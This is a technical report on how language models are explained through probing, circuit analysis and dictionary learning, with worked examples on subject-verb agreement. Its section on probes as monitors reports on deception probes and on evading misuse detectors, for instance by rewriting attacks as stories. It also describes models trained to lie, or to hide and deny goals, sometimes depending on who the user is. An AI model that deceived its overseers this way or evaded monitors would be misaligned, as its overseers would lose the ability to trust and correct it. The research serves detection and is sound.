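# Dictionary learning, probing and circuit analysis as explanations of language models

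## How language models hold information, and three ways to explain it

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. Nobody writes these computations by hand. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the network predicts text well, and the result is like a program without comments or variable names. This report covers three ways to explain it. Linear probing tests what information is carried by the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Circuit analysis traces which parts of the network cause an output. Sparse dictionary learning splits the activations into a large set of rarely active pieces, in the hope that each piece means something.

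One example can illustrate all three methods. The unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" must continue with "are" rather than "is", because an English verb agrees with the head of its subject, "keys", not with the nearest noun. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested an older type of language network on sentences of this kind. A noun like "cabinet" is called an "agreement attractor" because it comes between the subject and the verb and is singular where the subject is plural, or the reverse. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever that noun is an attractor. The network, which was trained to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, had an overall error rate of 0.83%. With a plural subject and an attractor just before the verb, the error rate was 5.4%, compared with about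 1% when no noun intervened.

The example is also convenient because replacing "keys" with "key" changes the right answer without altering the rest of the sentence.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here we assume that each of the five words is one token. The transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

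Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the name "residual stream" to the running vector that results: for each token, it is the sum of the original lookup vector and everything that the layers so far have added. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's work as

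h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and f(l) is what the MLP adds. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The word "activation" will mean the list of numbers that the network computes at one such place for one token, whether in the residual stream or inside an MLP.

Attention is the part of the model that moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key determines how much weight each token gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the product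 to the current token's stream. So which tokens a head copies from is computed separately from what it copies.

Given "The keys to the cabinet", a transformer predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last token, "cabinet". The information that the subject is plural enters three words earlier, at "keys", so an attention head or chain of heads has to move it to "cabinet".

The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. A common nonlinear function, and the one assumed below, is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the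 neurons of a deep model pass information through a stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 2, then "are" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Leaving aside a rescaling step, that difference is the dot product of the final stream vector and a fixed direction, the unembedding vector of "are" minus that of "is". Much of the work on this sort of behaviour is a search for what moves the final vector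 along such a direction.

### Features as directions

Reading a list of several thousand numbers requires a guess about its format. The usual guess, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents each of its features as a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not anyone has found or named it. A concept is a property that a human can name, such as "the subject is plural". Whether a given model has a feature that matches a given concept is an open question.

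Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break the hypothesis into two claims. Features that are present together add up, and the strength of a feature is the length of its contribution. In symbols,

activation ≈ x1·d1 + x2·d2 + x3·d3 + …

where each d is a feature's direction and each x its strength on the text in question. The strengths may depend on the text in very complicated ways. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear.

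There is a decent architectural argument for this. Each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a more complicated code would take several layers to decode. The argument is stronger at the end of the network, because the logits are linear in the final vector by construction. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the best-known mathematical results in favour of linear structure cover only that last layer. The evidence for earlier layers has to come from experiments.

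The experimental evidence for the plural is good. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, studied BERT, a transformer that fills in blanked-out words rather than predicting the next one. They gave it sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with the verb blanked out. In the 768-dimensional activations at the subject, they found up to eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects. They then pushed the activations to the opposite side along those directions and let the model finish its computation. At layer 8, BERT chose the right verb form 91.7% of the time before the push and the wrong one 84.6% of the time after it. The same push applied to words other than nouns and verbs did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, while a push along eight random directions made them far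 worse.

However, the strongest results came from moving the coordinates to the other side, four times as far out as they had originally been, although smaller changes produced a weaker version of the same pattern. And changing only the activation at the subject in layer 8 produced the wrong verb in just 42.5% of cases, because in sentences with a second cue to number, such as another verb that agrees with the subject, information about number had spread to other words. By the last layer, it was at the position of the missing verb.

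The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, looks false. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B in which the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because finding one concept that isn't a direction doesn't show that others aren't. Results can also depend on the choice of concept. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers did poorly (62–75%) at telling black pieces from white ones, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity means little unless the model, layer, concept and test data are specified.

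### More features than dimensions

Some neurons have one clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. So even if features are directions, many of them don't line up with single neurons, and one can't explain a network just by writing down what each neuron means. Polysemantic neurons also make wiring diagrams hard to read. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them could reflect any of 25 possible connections between meanings.

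The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A case small enough to compute by hand shows how this is possible and what its drawbacks are.

Take a layer with only two dimensions, a plane, and put three features in it. Give each a direction of length one, 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−1/2, √3/2), d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

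A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, passed through a ReLU. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. Each active feature therefore lowers the readings of the other two, an effect called interference.

| What is active | Activation | Dot products with d1, d2, d3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
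| Feature 1 at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | (0.50, 0.87) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Feature 1 at strength 1, feature 2 at 1/2 | (0.75, 0.43) | 3/4, 0, −3/4 | 3/4, 0, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, because the interference it causes in the other readings is negative and the ReLU sets those readings to zero. When two are active at full strength, the correct two readings are positive, but each is half its true value. A weaker feature active alongside a strong one reads as zero. When all three are active together, they cancel and every reading is zero.

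So the scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is off most of the time and few are on together. It also explains polysemantic neurons. If the two coordinates are neurons whose values can be negative, the first takes the value 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for features 2 and 3. It therefore responds to all three features, and neither neuron responds to only one.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find such arrangements on its own. They trained tiny networks to compress a set of invented features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks gave perpendicular directions to the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks began to represent extra ones in directions that were not perpendicular. Five equally important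 features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in the plane. For three features, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Without the ReLU, representing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

Interference of −1/2, as in the plane, is severe, but spaces with more dimensions allow less interference. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions are needed to store m features when at most k are active at once. If a dot product must recover every feature to within a fixed error, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and the minimum is not much lower. Because m enters only through its logarithm, doubling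 the dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit, while allowing twice as many features to be active at once requires about four times the dimensions.

Their result also shows that storing features linearly is different from being able to read them linearly, two things people often confuse. In the third row of the table, the dot product misses feature 2 completely, but searching for the smallest non-negative strengths that add up to (0.75, 0.43) recovers exactly 1 and 1/2. With nonlinear decoding of this kind, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k rather than k², apart from a logarithmic factor. However, a real network may not be able to do such decoding itself, and features it cannot use would be a strange basis for explaining it.

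The premise that real language models work this way is disputed. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful, and *Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open how much carries over from toy networks to real ones.

### Three questions about one sentence

For the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", probing tests whether a simple classifier can tell from the activation at some layer and token that the subject is plural. Circuit analysis identifies which heads and MLPs carry the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase and raise the logit of "are" above that of "is". Dictionary learning learns a large set of directions without labels and identifies the few that add up to the activation at "cabinet". Researchers then check whether one of those few represents a plural subject.

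Probing is the oldest of the three. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image networks. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. They found that the classes became easier to separate at almost every successive layer. Their probes predicted the same image classes as the networks, but they noted that any other set of labels could be used. By 2017, several groups were probing language networks for grammar.

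Circuit analysis in its present form goes back to *Zoom In*. After spending, by their estimate, thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand, and that similar features and circuits recur across networks. Their best examples came from vision models. In InceptionV1, they could tell from the weights how detectors of short curved segments combine into a detector of longer curves. They also found a clean car detector in one layer whose signal was spread in the next layer over neurons that mostly detected dogs, and they named this superposition.

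The difficulty became clear when the programme moved to language. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues came to understand transformers of one or two layers well, but only by leaving out the MLPs, with which they reported much less success. The dictionary papers of 2023 were an attempt to solve that problem. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a large dictionary. These units are now usually called latents, to avoid prejudging whether they match the model's features. Most of the analysis concerned a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron, and the largest dictionary had 131,072. Cunningham and colleagues independently pursued the same idea in a manuscript that year. Bricken and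 colleagues said they were agnostic about whether a model is really composed of such units or whether the units are only a convenient description after the fact.

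## Probing as a test of what information activations carry

In probing, a researcher names a concept in advance, whereas the latents of a sparse autoencoder come without labels and must be interpreted afterwards. The researcher collects labelled examples of the concept, trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activations, and measures the classifier's error rate on examples it has not seen.

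The best argument for probing is that it tests claims that have a definite meaning before the experiment, such as "the activations at layer 8 carry the grammatical number of the subject", and the experiment can show that they are false. Nobody has to read through a list of texts and judge whether they have something in common. Probing also takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

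### From labelled sentences to accuracy by layer

Let h be the activation at one layer and token, and let y be 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. A logistic-regression probe consists of a vector w, with one weight for each dimension of h, and a constant b:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the subject is plural. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average, over the training examples, of

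−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The difference-of-means probe needs no such training. If μ1 is the average activation for plural subjects and μ0 the average for singular ones, then

w = μ1 − μ0 and b = −w·(μ1 + μ0)/2

and the prediction is "plural" whenever w·h + b is positive, which happens when h lies on the plural side of the midpoint between the two averages. Both methods yield a direction, w. Logistic regression can tilt its direction to cancel out things that vary within each class, so it often separates the training data better, but it can also exploit accidents of that data. The difference of means has a second use: as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, researchers also add it to activations to change what a model does.

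For the agreement sentence, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Write a few thousand phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", half of them with a plural subject, and pair each kind of subject equally often with singular and plural second nouns.
2. Run the model on every phrase and save the activation at the last word after each layer. The model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Set some phrases aside for testing, with nouns that do not occur in the rest.
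4. Fit a separate probe for each layer on the remaining phrases.
5. Measure each probe's accuracy on the test phrases and plot it against the layer.

At the bottom of the network, the probe's accuracy should be 50%, because the lookup vector for "cabinet" is the same whether the subject is singular or plural. If accuracy is well above 50% at some later layer, attention must have brought the subject's number to "cabinet" by then. The same plot for "keys" would be less informative, because the lookup vector for "keys" already carries the number.

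The choice of token also matters in practice. Hao and Linzen trained their probes on 4,000 activations at a time. In layers 10 to 12, the directions they found at the subject had no effect on BERT's verbs. When they trained the probes at the position of the missing verb, pushing activations along the resulting direction in layer 12 cut the share of correct verbs to 7.6%.

Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

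Another variant limits how many entries of w can be nonzero. If h holds the activations of an MLP's neurons, a probe limited to one nonzero entry tests whether a single neuron tracks the concept, and raising the limit shows how widely the model spreads the concept across neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied these sparse probes in case studies whose subjects included factual knowledge, neurons that respond to the context of a text, and polysemantic neurons in early layers.

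### Whether the probe does the work itself

A probe's high accuracy might reflect what the probe itself learned rather than what the model worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. In part-of-speech tagging, each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags. For the control version, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always have tag 12. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

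"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares how well probes predict real and random part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the transformers discussed here. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It was only 0.1 points better on real tags but far better at memorising random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags, whereas dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

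Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to recognise, rather than that it represents parts of speech better.

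Even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right, so a simple probe can still memorise. Selectivity is too rough a guide to subtract as a correction. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the total information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A probe that has to memorise a lot scores badly on this measure, even without a control task.

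Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to each problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

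### Information that the model does not use

The main objection to probing as a form of explanation is that even a simple, selective and accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Training may leave information in the activations that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect it as readily as information the model does use.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the objection on BERT. They trained a linear probe on the activations to predict a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. (Hao and Linzen later found their number directions in the same way.) Then they fed the altered final-layer activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. For comparison,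 they removed the same number of random directions. In this experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
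| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes can decode part of speech from BERT's activations, and removing it harms the model's predictions far more than removing random directions. In a version of the test with the word blanked out, removing part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, and in some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Performance recovered when Elazar and colleagues supplied the part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output layer.

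Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removal (0.085), although six points are too few to establish much about a correlation.

The experiment has weaknesses. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing as many random ones was nearly as destructive, so the last row is poor evidence. The result on phrase boundaries applies only to the last step of the computation. With the word blanked out, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, slightly more than the random control did, and the middle layers were the most sensitive. BERT may well use phrase boundaries earlier in the computation but not at the end. Elazar and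 colleagues also warn that their procedure removes only the information a linear probe can find and whatever correlates with it.

### How a probe learns the wrong property

That last warning also applies to ordinary probes, as a small example shows. In this example, activations at the last word of the phrase have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The second is 2 if the most recent noun is plural and −2 if it is singular. The training set contains only phrases in which both nouns agree in number, such as "The keys to the cabinets" and "The key to the cabinet". The average activation is (1, 2) for plural subjects and (−1, −2) for singular ones, so the difference-of-means probe has w = (2, 4) and b = 0.

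| Phrase | Activation | Score with w = (2, 4) | Score with w = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| The key to the cabinet | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| The keys to the cabinet | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| The key to the cabinets | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

A positive score means "plural". The first probe is right on every phrase like those in its training set, including new ones, so its held-out accuracy is 100%. It is always wrong on the other two kinds of phrase, because its score depends mostly on the number of the nearest noun. Training on all four kinds in equal numbers gives averages of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so w = (2, 0), and the score depends only on the number of the subject. The activations already carried this information when the first probe was trained, and only the training data changed between the two probes.

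Real cases are seldom this clear, and comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text helps to judge them. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a user's request called for with 94% accuracy, but only 60% when the wording was misleading. A classifier that only counts words fell from 83% to 39% on the same sets, so the probes picked up something beyond vocabulary. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), by contrast, probes for a writer's language proficiency reached an average agreement score of 0.587 on familiar collections of essays but 0.379 on new ones, and their lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. They had apparently learned to recognise languages and essay topics.

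### Pushing along the probe's direction

Probers answer these objections by intervening on activations. If w stands for a concept that the model uses, moving an activation along w should change the output as a change in that concept would. Hao and Linzen ran this kind of test when they reversed subject number. A board game allowed a more demanding test because its rules determine exactly what the output should become.

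In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a grid and flip each other's discs by enclosing them. The model received only lists of moves, with one token for each square, and no information about the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

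Li and colleagues used probes to test whether a model trained to predict Othello moves kept track of the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the untrained copy, so the probes alone could not account for the low error rate. The researchers then chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified it as holding a disc of the other colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer and compared the model's top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game can reach.

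Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure of linear probes to the labels. Their linear probes, mentioned earlier, succeeded once the labels were "mine" and "yours". The players take turns and the model predicts moves for both, so a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer flipped a disc with 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the intervention, and adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors per case.

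The Othello-GPT results are about as strong as evidence from probes gets, but they don't fully explain the model. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Interventions on the model's representation of the board still worked in those positions, so the model may compute legal moves in more than one way. Othello is also easier to probe than language because the true state of the board is always known.

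### Probes as monitors

Much current work on probes aims to detect misuse or deception. A classifier that runs alongside the model and needs little compute is useful for this even if it explains little. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings shaped the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini.

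The simplest probe averages w·h over every token of the prompt. After training on short prompts, it missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, because averaging dilutes the signal. Ten tokens that each score 10 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens raise the average by only 0.001. A redesigned probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score. It missed 3% of the long attacks, without any training on long prompts. It was nearly as accurate as a language model given the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and passing its least certain 8% of cases to such a model seemed to work better than using either alone. The redesigned probe is still easy to deliberately evade, and it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as parts of a story.

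Deception is harder to probe for because even the labels are debatable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it was trained. The model states the same fact twice, once when told to pretend to be honest and once when told to pretend to be deceptive. A logistic regression learns to predict the instruction from the activations during the statement. Its input excludes the last five tokens, so it can't simply detect whether the statement is true. The probe scored above 0.96 AUROC in situations unlike its training data, such as a model concealing insider trading.

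Later work found this approach less successful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, which lowered the figure to 73.2%. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689. Probes trained on the individual datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations separated honest from deceptive answers within those datasets, but transfer from one kind of deception to another failed. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for less than 3%.

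von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the properties that such probes read by mistake. In one of their tests, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer comes in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so that truth and obedience point in opposite directions. On Llama 3.3 70B, nearly every earlier probe scored far below chance, which means that it ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. Another test placed true and false answers under the same prompt, which told the model to play someone like a flat-earther. One probe that had scored 0.901 when the prompts differed fell to 0.328.

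The remedy, as in the two-coordinate example, was to balance the training data. von Klinski and colleagues added training cases in which the instructions demanded the wrong answer, and their linear probe then scored 0.976 under the shared prompt. Similarly, Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, restored AUROC to about 0.98 on unfamiliar writing styles by varying the style of the training texts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a geometric account of such failures, in which a change of context rotates and rescales the direction for truth without destroying it. But researchers can balance the data only against confusions they have thought of. On Gemma 4, one older probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confusions almost perfectly but scored 0.171 under the shared prompt.

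Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that had learned to lie in training, not just in response to a prompt, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held the beliefs they denied. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had typically reached a balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but they reached 0.50 to 0.65 on these models.

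Training on more data has since improved probes considerably. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts whose text is enough to determine whether the final statement is false. They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work. A model with a certain goal and a model without it can both deny having it in the same words, so the text doesn't show which denial is a lie. The probes distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.90 or more for five of the eight models. The test included only lies that were also evident from the models' hidden reasoning, so it may have favoured clear cases. A much simpler method did about as well on average. It asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities the model gives to an admission and a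 denial.

One of the eight models had its goal only when talking to enterprise customers. When it denied the goal to free-tier users, the probe flagged just 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may in some sense not believe it has the goal.

Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. That is fine for a monitor, but Hewitt and Liang's worry applies again if the probe is used as an explanation, because a probe that powerful may well compute things that the model does not.

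### What a good probe result leaves open

If a probe is accurate and selective, even on examples that break the likely correlations, then a simple calculation can recover the concept from a particular layer and token, on text like the test text. If moving the activations along the probe's direction also changes the output as predicted, then later layers respond to that direction. We can conclude much less from a failed probe. Hao and Linzen note that their method could never prove that BERT does not use a linear encoding, and linear probes for black and white pieces failed on Othello-GPT even though it encoded the board linearly.

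A successful probe does not explain how the information got into the activations or how the model uses it. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a probe can show that the information that "keys" is plural has reached "cabinet" by a certain layer, but not which attention heads moved it there or which later components use it to favor "are".

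## Circuit analysis as a search for causes

Circuit analysts try to answer the questions about mechanism that probing leaves open. In their view, an explanation must name the parts of the model behind a behaviour, state what each one does, and correctly predict the effect of interfering with them. Those parts form a subgraph called the circuit. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another.

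The best argument for treating circuit analysis as a search for causes is that neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know a network's full causal graph, including every parameter, can read every variable at once, and can intervene as often as they like. But they have no labels for what the parts mean.

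### Patching one activation

The basic experiment is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The key to the cabinet", which differs only in the number of the subject.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved clean value and let everything after it compute as usual.

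The outcome is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose this difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one, and that patching one head's output at "cabinet" brings it to 1.5. The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) applies the same formula to a whole circuit by patching everything outside it.

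If one head passes the plural to a second head, both can score 0.75, because restoring either one restores the same signal. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the head is responsible for three quarters of the effect.

Patching the whole residual stream at one token shows the route the information takes. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at "keys", so patching there scores 1 and patching anywhere else scores 0. After the last layer, only the stream at "cabinet" affects the prediction, so patching there scores 1. Researchers can look for the responsible heads in the layers where the effect moves from one token to the other.

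Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree when two heads both bring the plural to "cabinet". If either head is enough, restoring one scores 1, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both, restoring one changes nothing, but corrupting one removes the behaviour.

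Besides values from a matched prompt, common replacements include zeros, an average over many prompts, and values computed from noisy inputs (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). An average removes only the information that varies among those prompts. If they all call for a verb next, the average keeps that information. Zeros remove it too, but can put the network in a state that it never reaches on ordinary text.

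### Paths, gradients and automated search

Patching a head's output changes the input to every later component, so a large effect could mean that the head raises the logit of "are" directly or that it feeds another head that does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to separate these cases. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one head's contribution to the input of one chosen receiver and leave it unchanged everywhere else. If the head contributed u on the original prompt and u′ on the other one, the receiver receives the stream minus u plus u′. In the paper's version, the change can also reach the receiver through MLPs, but not through other attention heads.

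Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, and there are many more edges than components. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead. If m is the logit difference and a is an activation,

change in m ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every activation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a first-order Taylor approximation. Edge attribution patching applies it to the connections between components.

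The estimate fails when the response isn't close to a straight line. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), and a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean one. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two runs. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which matches the true effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual compromise as shortlisting components by gradient and then checking them with exact patching.

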